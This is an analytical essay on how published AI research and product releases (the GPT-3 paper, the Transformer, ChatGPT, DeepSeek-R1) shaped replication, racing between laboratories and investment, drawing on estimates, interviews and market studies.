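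OPT-175B was the only known completed model intended to replicate GPT-3. On 14 tests given to both models, its accuracy was about 2 percent lower on average, which just met Cottier's standard for a successful replication. He therefore estimated that replication took about 23 months, one of his main findings. Readers objected that OPT-175B was noticeably worse in use. Cottier later agreed in a comment that he would probably not have called it a successful replication if he had started the project again, and in January 2023 he added a note that it was very likely much less capable overall. The deliberate copy therefore probably fell short of GPT-3, while DeepMind and Google succeeded in building something better.

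### What slowed others down, and what helped them

Cottier concluded that computing power was the largest obstacle to developing models like GPT-3. It cost each developer roughly 1 to 10 million dollars, and he estimates that it made up 87 percent of the combined cost of computing and salaries (with a 90 percent interval of 64 to 98 percent). But the cost of computing fell quickly. Including experiments and failed runs, he estimates it at about 49 million dollars for GPT-3 and 6 million for OPT-175B. Most of the drop came from better chips, which did not depend on OpenAI's disclosures.

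Expertise was the second obstacle to training a model the size of GPT-3. The work must be divided among hundreds or thousands of chips that are all kept busy, which takes different skills from designing the model. With the possible exception of BLOOM, an open model built by a large international collaboration, only teams of ten or more people at AI laboratories succeeded. EleutherAI couldn't get enough chips, so it never found out whether it had the skills. Its lead developer, Sid Black, put the chance that it did at 40 to 50 percent. Cottier thinks that is too high but still puts the chance above 20 percent.

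Open software reduced the need for expertise. In September 2019, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had released Megatron-LM, a program for dividing training among many chips. In 2021, its researchers published a paper on using the program with thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs (an Israeli start-up), EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all built on this software. OpenAI kept its own training software private, but this therefore delayed others only a little. Cottier guesses that releasing OpenAI's software would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta, with its larger staff, two weeks.

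Some groups also got their computing power for free. French research agencies gave 3 million euros' worth to BLOOM, and CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, let EleutherAI use its chips for free. Leahy told the researcher Toby Shevlane that CoreWeave planned to buy more Nvidia chips to rent to people training large models, and that it wanted EleutherAI to find out what those customers would need. CoreWeave was planning the purchase because it expected demand for models like GPT-3.

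But Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities above both sponsorship and open software as a cause of the models that followed. The effect of publicity is the hardest of the three to measure, and he examines it by asking how surprising GPT-3 was.

### Was GPT-3 early?

If GPT-3 arrived when people expected it, other labs were probably already working on something similar, and OpenAI's announcement would have changed their plans very little. Cottier estimated the expected arrival date in three ways.

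For his first estimate, he extended several trend lines for the computing power of earlier AI systems until they reached GPT-3's level. Depending on which systems he included, this happened 9, 17, 22, 33 or 75 months after GPT-3 was published. He gave the 17-month figure the most weight and arrived at an average of about 25 months. These lines describe typical systems, but GPT-3 was the most expensive of its time. His second estimate adjusts for this. Systems using ten times the trend's computing power were common, so he looked for the date when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's total, which was only 2 months after publication. The third estimate is one researcher's remark that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year earlier than they would have gone otherwise.

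| Estimate | Months early | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in computing power | 25 | 30% | 7.5 |
| Upper range of the trend | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| One researcher's view | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |
| Weighted total | | | 10.9 |

So he concludes that GPT-3 came 11 months early, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. The interval follows from giving each estimate a margin of 10 months either way and treating the errors as independent. The weighted margins are 3, 5 and 2 months, which combine to √(3² + 5² + 2²), or about 6. As he notes, the first two estimates use the same data, so their errors are probably related and the interval should be wider. If the first two errors were perfectly correlated and the third were independent, the interval would be roughly 3 to 19 months. If all three were perfectly correlated, the margins would add up to 10 months, and the interval would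 be 1 to 21 months.

The choice of weights affects the total more than this correction does. Most of the 11 months comes from the first estimate, which Cottier trusts less than the second. Leaving out the 75-month line lowers the first estimate to about 19 months and the total to about 9. Someone who thinks the second method is right, because leading laboratories would have spent well above the trend anyway, would conclude that GPT-3 was hardly early.

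### Did it speed up Google and DeepMind?

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11-month figure and lowered it because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising, and because interest in such models had been growing at the leading laboratories since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about either laboratory's plans. He also estimates that anyone else would have needed six months to reach GPT-3's abilities independently, but he took that figure from his first estimate, so it does not confirm it.

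The researcher who spoke of a year's push recalled that other groups were already training ever larger models and getting better results, but that not everyone saw size as the main reason. Cottier also points out that nobody announced a GPT-3-like model for a year afterwards, although building one takes less than a year, which suggests that the others started late. But DeepMind finished Gopher within seven months and didn't announce it at the time, so the lack of announcements doesn't show that nobody was building such models.

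Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, gave Cottier the most direct account of DeepMind's decision to scale up its language models. DeepMind began doing so soon after Irving moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, for research on communication and AI safety. That was more than six months before the GPT-3 paper. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", so it seems to have strengthened an existing project.

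Irving did not specify what he meant by "GPT-3", and Cottier could not separate three possible sources of the push:

- People at DeepMind may have known about the model before OpenAI announced it. Staff at two leading laboratories told Cottier that information does sometimes leak between them.
- The paper may have persuaded DeepMind's managers that a model of this size was worth its cost.
- The publicity after outsiders began using GPT-3 may have persuaded them.

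If word had already reached DeepMind, OpenAI would not have slowed it much by withholding the paper. If the publicity mattered most, OpenAI might have had more effect by restricting access to the model than by withholding the paper.

The wider public's attention clearly came from the demonstrations rather than the paper. OpenAI had written the paper to avoid hype and published it without its usual blog post. For the next six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their eventual peak. They rose sharply after 11 July and peaked in the week of 19 July. Shevlane found the same pattern in about 63,000 Twitter posts. The most popular posts came from early users of the programming interface who showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. But public attention is weak evidence of what DeepMind's managers knew. The dates don't settle whether the paper or the publicity influenced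 DeepMind either, because it trained Gopher in November and December, after both.

Google shows more clearly how important attention can be. It had the money and staff to build something like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but Turc was unsure whether it would have been a priority. Cottier estimates that Google took about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper to surpass the model, while DeepMind took seven. Google probably learned more from the paper about whether training a large model was worthwhile than about how to do it. This fits Christiano's claim that people who already follow a capability closely react least to news about it, although both laboratories had many experts.

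Evidence of racing is mixed. An OpenAI staff member told Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper, partly out of concern about advanced AI, and that the wait was tense because another laboratory might publish first. Cottier guesses that the paper could have come out four months sooner. Nobody else published first, so OpenAI kept its lead despite the delay. DeepMind could have published Gopher about nine months sooner, and Google kept its LaMDA language model private, mainly for ethical reasons according to Turc. GPT-3 may well have led both laboratories to train larger models sooner, but they don't seem to have rushed to release them to the public in these two years.

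### Chain-of-thought prompting

Christiano's example of multiple discovery, chain-of-thought prompting, also began with GPT-3. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a history of the technique, early users of OpenAI's programming interface and players of AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, first found it. In July 2020, they noticed that GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems but could often solve them if the user set up a conversation in which a character worked through the steps. EleutherAI and several academic groups later found the same thing.

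Writing out the steps of a problem helps because errors compound. If a model gets each of five steps right 90 percent of the time, it gets all five right 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If writing out the steps raises the success rate on each to 99 percent, the total rises to 95 percent. Judging by the same history, a model might have to be more than ten times larger to improve as much without the technique.

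The prompts still took some work to find. One participant in the discussion under *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early post on the technique, recalled almost giving up several times. But the search took a few hours with a model that somebody else had paid for, while finding out that a model of GPT-3's size was worth building cost tens of millions of dollars. The quick rediscovery of a prompt is therefore weak evidence that other laboratories would soon have built GPT-3 itself.

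People with access to a model can discover things its developer has not published. Users found chain-of-thought prompting through OpenAI's programming interface, without OpenAI having to explain it. But the technique came into wide use only after January 2022, when Google researchers published a paper that named it and tested it systematically. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Google's PaLM on a set of school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 percent. The paper appeared 18 months after the technique was first discovered, which suggests that publication can speed up the use of an idea that many people have already had.

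### More money, or better use of it?

Direct spending on GPT-3-like models was modest. A dozen models, at $1 million to $10 million of computing power each, come to between $12 million and $120 million. Such a model was a small project for Naver, which had assets of about $13 billion, but a large one for AI21 Labs, which had raised $34.5 million before it announced its model in 2021.

Some of this spending was a response to OpenAI withholding GPT-3's weights. Meta and the BLOOM team both said they built open models because outside researchers could not get full access to existing ones. If OpenAI had released the weights, Meta might have saved much of the $6 million that OPT-175B cost. Withholding weights to limit investment may therefore cause some extra spending, although releasing GPT-3's weights would also have let more people build on it.

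Venture investors put in more than the models cost. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, raised 124 million dollars that May. Cohere, a Canadian company founded by former Google researchers in 2019, raised 40 million in September 2021 and another 125 million the following February. AI21 Labs raised 64 million in July 2022. GPT-3 gave investors a good reason to fund companies like these, but it isn't clear how much of the money depended on its publication. Anthropic's founders included people who had worked on GPT-3, so they didn't need a paper to learn what it could do. Their investors may have needed a public demonstration, or may have trusted the founders. Venture funding across all technology also reached a record in 2021. Microsoft had agreed to invest a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019, ten months before the GPT-3 paper.

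GPT-3 probably increased investment for a time, mainly by bringing forward projects that large laboratories would have started anyway. A reasonable guess is that Google and DeepMind started theirs six months earlier, but the evidence would also fit a month or a year. The case that GPT-3 attracted additional money is stronger for start-ups and sponsors such as CoreWeave, which had less in-house knowledge to rely on, though nobody seems to have compared their funding with that of similar companies elsewhere in technology.

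The effect on the quality of investment is easier to estimate. Cottier calculates that publishing the hyperparameters saved anyone replicating GPT-3 about 8 percent of the computing cost (1 to 20 percent), or roughly 440,000 dollars. The scaling laws told developers something more valuable, which was how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data. But their advice turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra computing power into larger models. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should increase model size and data at about the same rate. Their formula is

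*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of pieces of text in the training data. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. The computing power needed is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*.

| | GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | Same loss at the lowest computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (*N*) | 175 billion | 15 billion |
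| Pieces of text (*D*) | 300 billion | 1,170 billion |
| Error from model size | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Error from lack of data | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Loss (*L*) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A much smaller model trained on more data could have reached the same loss with a third of the computing power, though equal loss does not guarantee equal skill at every task. DeepMind tested the idea with a model called Chinchilla, which did considerably better than Gopher using the same amount of computing power, a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data.

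Developers who followed OpenAI's published method copied its mistake. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, even though Gopher was larger. DeepMind then published a correction that any developer could use, and it offered a far larger gain than the 8 percent from GPT-3's hyperparameters. The paper came about two months too late for Meta, which had finished training OPT-175B around January 2022.

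## The Transformer paper and ChatGPT: a published method and an unpublished one

GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all used the Transformer, a network design that eight researchers at Google described in full in June 2017. ChatGPT uses it too, but when OpenAI opened the chatbot to the public on 30 November 2022, it published only a short outline of how it had trained the model. Engineers adopted the Transformer within a year, though large investments were slow to follow. Google was reorganising its AI work within weeks of ChatGPT's release, even though competitors had learned little from it about OpenAI's methods.

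A language model has to work out how the words in a text relate to each other. In "the cat ignored the dog because it was asleep", it needs to connect "it" with "cat". Earlier networks, called recurrent networks, read one word at a time and carried a summary forward, so they tended to lose track of distant words. They also made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A Transformer compares words with each other directly, in an operation called attention. For each word it calculates three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that word *i* gives to word *j* is

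*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ/√*d*),

where *d* is the length of a key and the sum runs over all the words being compared. The network then averages the words' values using these weights. If "it" were compared only with "cat" and "dog", and the terms *q*·*k*/√*d* were 2 and 0, "it" would take 88 percent of its information from "cat". During training the comparisons for a whole text can run at the same time, which lets developers train larger networks on more text.

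### How the Transformer spread

Google's competitors could use the Transformer design immediately. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, later recalled that OpenAI switched from recurrent networks to Transformers right away. OpenAI published the first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the paper. Google published BERT, a Transformer it later used in its search engine, that October. By 2024, other papers had cited the Transformer paper more than 100,000 times, according to Nvidia.

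Without the paper, much of this would probably still have happened a little later. Researchers in Montreal had added attention to a recurrent network for translation in 2014, and in May 2017 Facebook published a translation system that replaced recurrence with another method. A rival might well have combined the two ideas within a year or two. But that is a guess, and a year's delay in 2017 would have mattered to OpenAI, which had few other ways to match Google.

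"Attention Is All You Need" mainly raised the quality of investment. Its effect on the amount is harder to trace, but the careers of its eight authors are one place to look. All eight had left Google by 2023, and seven co-founded companies.

| Authors | Company | Large funding rounds to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan Gomez | Cohere (language models) | $40 million, September 2021; $125 million, February 2022; $270 million, June 2023 |
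| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | Adept (software agents) | $65 million, April 2022; $350 million, March 2023 |
| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | Essential AI (business software) | $57 million, December 2023 |
| Noam Shazeer | Character.AI (chatbots) | $150 million, March 2023 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Inceptive (drug design) | $100 million, September 2023 |
| Llion Jones | Sakana AI (language models) | $30 million, January 2024 |
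| Illia Polosukhin | NEAR (blockchain) | $150 million, January 2022; $350 million, April 2022 |

The eighth author, Łukasz Kaiser, joined OpenAI. Excluding NEAR, which had turned from AI to blockchain by then, these rounds total about 230 million dollars in the five and a half years between the paper and ChatGPT, and about 960 million in the following 14 months. Growing companies would have raised some of the increase anyway, and Vaswani and Parmar had already left Adept when it raised its second round. Still, investors could have known since 2017 who had invented the Transformer, and they paid far more for that expertise once they had seen a product people wanted.

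In 2024 Google also reportedly spent about 2.7 billion dollars on a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, the host introduces him as one of the leaders of Gemini, Google's family of language models.

### The response to ChatGPT

ChatGPT was not much of a technical surprise. OpenAI had already published a paper on its main training method, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a language model more helpful, and had been selling access to similar models. Meta had already released a similar public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, and no funding boom followed.

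Google also had the technology. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, worked on its chatbot until 2020, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, and a Google spokesman defended the company's caution by citing the gap between a research prototype and a product safe for daily use. Google's executives also doubted that people would want a chatbot that often made things up, according to the newsletter essay *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and an estimated 100 million in two months, so the new information from its success was largely about customer demand. Experts who had underestimated that demand could learn as much from it as outsiders, so the case doesn't fit Christiano's argument about insiders well.

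| Date | Event | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google publishes the Transformer | |
| June 2018 | OpenAI publishes the first GPT model | 12 months |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agrees to invest $1 billion in OpenAI | 25 months |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | 35 months |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Google executives issue a "Code Red" to focus on AI | Under 5 weeks |
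| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion | 8 weeks |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its own chatbot, Bard | 10 weeks |
| June 2023 | Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, raises $1.3 billion | 7 months |

The difference in delay is large, but it understates the paper's effect. ChatGPT is built on a Transformer, so the investment that followed its release was also an indirect result of the 2017 paper. A method may need years of further work before anyone can sell a product based on it, and by then investors are reacting to the product.

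Microsoft's investment is the weakest evidence that ChatGPT attracted money. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly in advanced talks in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and shown it to Microsoft privately, so Microsoft didn't need a public demonstration. ChatGPT may have raised the sum or sped up the signing, but the deal would probably have happened without it.

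Google's reaction is much stronger evidence and shows signs of racing. In January 2023 The Washington Post reported pressure inside Google and Meta to move faster, possibly at the expense of safety, based on interviews with six current and former employees. A leaked Google presentation from the same month proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept when releasing AI. By May, Google had relaxed its requirements for launching experimental AI tools to small groups and merged its Google Brain laboratory with DeepMind, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article based partly on interviews with 11 current and former employees. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, denied that going faster meant cutting corners. But Google was accepting more risk in response to ChatGPT, a demonstration that gave competitors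 hardly any method to copy.

It's less clear that OpenAI could have prevented this for long by waiting. Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That delayed the public's discovery of chatbots by about eight months at most, because OpenAI then released ChatGPT. According to press reports, OpenAI's managers had hurried partly because they feared that another company would release a chatbot first.

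In 2023, private AI investment shifted toward generative AI, though the total fell. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) reached about $25 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Private investment in AI as a whole fell from about $103 billion to $96 billion, while global venture funding fell by 38 percent, largely because interest rates had risen. If AI investment had also fallen by 38 percent, it would have been about $64 billion, or $32 billion less than it was. That gap is a very crude difference-in-differences estimate of the combined effect of ChatGPT and everything else that set AI apart that year. The totals come from different databases, and a single deal the size of Microsoft's could account for a third of the gap.

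OpenAI disclosed even less about GPT-4. When it released the model in March 2023, it published test scores, including a result around the top tenth of human candidates on a simulated American bar exam. It withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Rivals therefore knew what performance they had to match without knowing how OpenAI had achieved it.

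### Share prices and venture deals

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues measured how investors in listed companies responded to ChatGPT. They had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help with each of 19,265 work tasks, combined the tasks into 923 occupations, and used public employee profiles to estimate how exposed each American company's workforce was. They sorted the companies into five groups by exposure. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed group gained 0.44 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed, or almost 5 percent in total. The gap didn't begin before the release or close afterwards.

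Other news may also have affected share prices in those two weeks. On 30 November, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve signalled slower interest-rate rises, and American shares rose about 3 percent that day. Interest rates may affect companies with mostly office workers differently from companies with mostly manual workers. Eisfeldt and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for the overall market and other common influences on share prices. Their result also holds when they compare companies within the same industry or leave out technology firms.

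But the study measured the value of replacing labour. Companies whose staff did tasks that ChatGPT could do became more valuable because they could expect lower costs. Job advertisements fell by 8 percent, and wages by 0.6 percent, for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. The study is good evidence that a product release with almost no technical detail can change investors' beliefs quickly. The companies that gained did not necessarily spend more on AI, though, and most could not compete with OpenAI.

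Venture deals are closer to investment in AI itself, but the evidence is weaker. Two student theses, neither peer-reviewed, study these deals using difference-in-differences. The master's thesis *AI as a Signal* found no broad rise in funding for AI start-ups after the Transformer paper, but a strong rise after ChatGPT, especially for later-stage start-ups. The thesis attributes the contrast to the paper being hard for investors to understand. That is plausible, but investors may have understood the paper and seen no product to sell. A study of the period just after the paper would also miss money that arrived in 2021.

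*The Effects of Generative AI on Venture Capital Investment Decisions*, a bachelor's thesis by Hentschel (2024), reports a less favourable result for Germany. Using 635 venture deals with German AI companies between 2013 and 2024, Hentschel estimates that after ChatGPT the average deal shrank by 34 percent while the number of deals per month rose by 62 percent. Together, these estimates imply that total monthly investment rose by only about 7 percent (0.66 × 1.62 ≈ 1.07).

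He suggests that ChatGPT made investors more cautious, so that they spread smaller sums over more companies. But deals with companies outside AI shrank by about the same amount, and rising interest rates would explain the fall in both groups. The number of AI deals had also been rising since 2017, so some of the 62 percent increase may just be the earlier trend. The thesis gives little reason to think that ChatGPT reduced investment in German AI, or that it raised the total by much.

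### Why companies publish at all

Companies published more and more of their AI research, even though competitors could use it against them. *Publishing to Coordinate* (Jiao, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) reports that a group of large American listed firms published 2,592 AI papers in 2014 and 6,609 in 2019.

AI laboratories probably publish mainly to recruit researchers. DeepMind historically hired academics who wanted to build a publication record, and a laboratory that forbids papers would deprive them of a credential they need to return to academia. Cottier adds that publishing technical details makes a laboratory's results more credible, which also helps it attract good people. Jiao and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that companies also publish to persuade investors that their research is good, to gain access to academic networks, and to stop competitors from patenting similar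 ideas.

They propose that companies publish to get their suppliers to invest. A carmaker that plans to inspect parts with AI benefits more if its parts makers adopt compatible systems. A parts maker may hesitate to hire specialists, because the money would be wasted if the carmaker changed its mind. Published research gives the parts maker knowledge and some assurance that the carmaker is serious.

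To test this, Jiao and colleagues compared the number of AI papers a firm published each year between 2014 and 2019 with the number of AI-skilled employees at its suppliers a year later. They adjusted for fixed differences between firms and for the general trend in each year. One standard deviation more AI papers was associated with 7.1 percent more AI employees at suppliers, but patents had no such association. The link with papers was stronger where the firm and supplier had a new relationship or the supply chain was complicated, as one would expect if publishing reduces uncertainty.

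Jiao and colleagues found no significant link between a firm's AI papers and AI hiring by its competitors. This is some evidence against the idea that publishing makes rivals invest more, but a rival can apply a published method with its existing staff, and a count of employees would miss that improvement in quality. The sample also consists mostly of manufacturing and service companies before GPT-3, few of which were trying to build the most capable AI systems. They acknowledge that they have no natural experiment, so a firm that is about to use more AI might both publish more and privately tell its suppliers what to prepare for.

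Nvidia is an obvious supplier whose investment Google could influence. In March 2022, Nvidia announced a chip with circuits designed to speed up Transformers. Google benefits because it rents Nvidia's chips to cloud customers, although OpenAI benefits too.

At the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025, Hinton asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whether Google regretted publishing the Transformer paper. Dean answered "No", according to *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation* by Jacobs, who moderated the discussion. Dean was speaking in public as a Google executive, so his answer is weak evidence of how much the paper harmed the company. His decisions in 2023 are better evidence of how much he thought further papers would harm it.

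### When the laboratories stopped publishing

At a meeting in February 2023, Dean told Google's researchers that they could share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. In March, Sutskever told an interviewer that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research as openly as it had, Fox Business reported in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

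In 2022 Cottier was 70 percent confident that, in every following year until AI transformed the world, the three leading developers of language models would publish less openly on average than they did then. He thought the value of a technical lead and of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefits of openness as models improved. So far he has been right about the most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish test scores and safety assessments for theirs, but not enough detail to build one.

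In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules further, placing a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI and requiring researchers to get several approvals to publish. An embargo of this length can delay a rival by six months at most. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the Financial Times based its report on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some of them said that the company was also reluctant to publish work that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research.

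The rules may also have made it easier for rivals to hire DeepMind's staff. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to the research firm Zeki in Fortune (2026). Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing fits, but Google was also struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, which alone gave ambitious researchers a reason to leave. Dean announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to start a company with several colleagues, and Google will invest in it, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If researchers who leave because of the rules take methods with them, the rules partly fail to keep those methods secret.

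DeepMind still publishes some of its research. In 2025, the head of the start-up Iris.ai doubted that DeepMind would release anything like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. But in September 2026, Fortune reported that DeepMind had published predictions for the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, which are of little use to competitors building chatbots. Its priorities seem to have shifted. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarised a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within the past year.

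Investment in AI grew after 2023, when it should have slowed if published methods had been the main thing attracting money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and announced a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, and the large technology companies were still increasing their spending in 2026. Rivals also kept reacting to each other. After Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its competitors in late 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own (Fortune, 2026). Google had not explained how to build Gemini 3, and OpenAI was reacting to its test scores and rapid growth in users.

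This is fairly strong evidence that investment can grow quickly, and companies can race, without the leading laboratories publishing their methods. It doesn't show that publishing never mattered. The laboratories stopped publishing just as chatbots began to earn money, and that commercial success gave them a reason to keep secrets and investors a reason to invest. Suppose publishing adds 10 percentage points a year to the growth of AI spending, and ChatGPT would have raised that growth from 30 to 70 percent if the laboratories had kept publishing. If they stop in the same year, spending grows by 60 percent. Observers would see that growth had doubled, but not that secrecy had reduced it by 10 percentage points.

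Closing research in 2023 also could not undo earlier publication, so every laboratory could go on using the Transformer, the scaling laws and DeepMind's correction to them. Meta and other developers kept releasing methods and weights. If closure mainly made investment less efficient, because laboratories paid to rediscover each other's results, it could even have increased total spending.

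## DeepSeek-R1: an open release and the spending that followed, 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, that grew out of a hedge fund, released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained the model. The leading American laboratories were keeping their own methods secret. A week after the release, Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before. Investors feared that AI would need less computing power than they had assumed, but the largest technology companies went on to buy more computing power.

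### What DeepSeek released

R1 writes out a long series of steps before it answers, as in chain-of-thought prompting, but without being asked. OpenAI had demonstrated such a model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good results, and that o1 improved with more training and more time to think. Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of training it took, although OpenAI did not publish the algorithm and hid most of what o1 wrote while thinking. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI demonstrated o1.

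The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supplies the missing method. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks them, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Each answer then gets a score,

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the first kind and less likely to produce the second. Nobody has to write model solutions for it to copy. An early version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 problems of an American school mathematics contest, and its answers grew longer without anyone asking for that. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed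 English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added training on example texts to make R1.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same contest, against 79.2 for o1. It scored lower than o1 on a test of factual questions, 30.1 percent against 47.0. DeepSeek let anyone use and modify the weights, and the first version of the paper described two approaches that had failed. But DeepSeek withheld the training data and code, so outsiders could run R1 and imitate the method but could not repeat the training exactly.

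The training cost that most headlines quoted, about $5.6 million, was for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million hours of chip time for the final training run, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and excludes earlier research and experiments. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000, a figure that DeepSeek first gave in September 2025.

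*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a family of open models, suggests how much such totals can leave out. The models' developers used 1,024 chips for 36 hours to test four values of one setting for one stage of training. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, a quarter of DeepSeek's total for turning V3 into R1. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek was efficient, but a company with only $6 million could not have done the same.

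### The market fall of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on Monday 27 January, cutting its market value by roughly $590 billion. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) compares that day's closing prices with those of 24 January. An index of semiconductor companies lost 9.1 percent and the Nasdaq 100 lost 3.0 percent, while Meta, a major buyer of Nvidia's chips, gained 1.9 percent. He concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing power AI requires. He also warns that companies were reporting earnings at the time and that his figures are not causal estimates.

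The timing of the market's reaction makes the effect of disclosure hard to measure. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure on 26 December and the R1 weights on 20 January, but the market moved on 27 January. The new information that day was mostly about how much attention DeepSeek was getting. Its app had just overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, and *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how discussion of R1 spread on a social network, uses 27 January as the peak of public attention. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* counts R1 twice among its 29 releases, on 20 and 27 January. It includes the second date because the market moved then, so that date is a poor test of whether releases move the market.

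Zhao (2025), in the preliminary paper *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, avoids some of this problem by starting at the release. Zhao sorts American companies by how often their executives mentioned generative AI in earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, then compares their share returns from 21 to 28 January, adjusting for general market movements and two other common influences on share prices. The main sample leaves out AI developers and their hardware suppliers.

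Companies that had mentioned generative AI gained 1.2 percent relative to those that had not, or about $200 billion across 733 companies. The AI developers and hardware suppliers lost 4.6 percent. The gains did not reverse over the following month. They were larger among companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which stood to benefit most from a cheap model they could run on their own computers. Zhao finds an even stronger effect in China. In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, Li (2025) also reports a positive short-run reaction among 152 listed companies there.

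These results suggest that investors expected R1 to shift profit from companies that supply AI to companies that use it. They are weaker evidence about investment. Zhao also asked Chinese companies what they were doing with DeepSeek, and of the 925 that answered, 23.2 percent had deployed it and 31.6 percent planned to. Companies that use DeepSeek may have been more likely to answer, and some of them may only have replaced another model with it.

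### Fewer chips or more?

More efficient AI needs fewer chips per task, but the lower price makes more tasks worth doing. The total number of chips needed therefore depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a new method cuts the chips needed per task to a tenth and the price falls in proportion. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant *ε*, demand grows by a factor of 10^*ε* and the number of chips needed changes by a factor of 10^(*ε*−1).

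| Elasticity (*ε*) | Tasks done | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | About a third as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many | The same number |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as many |

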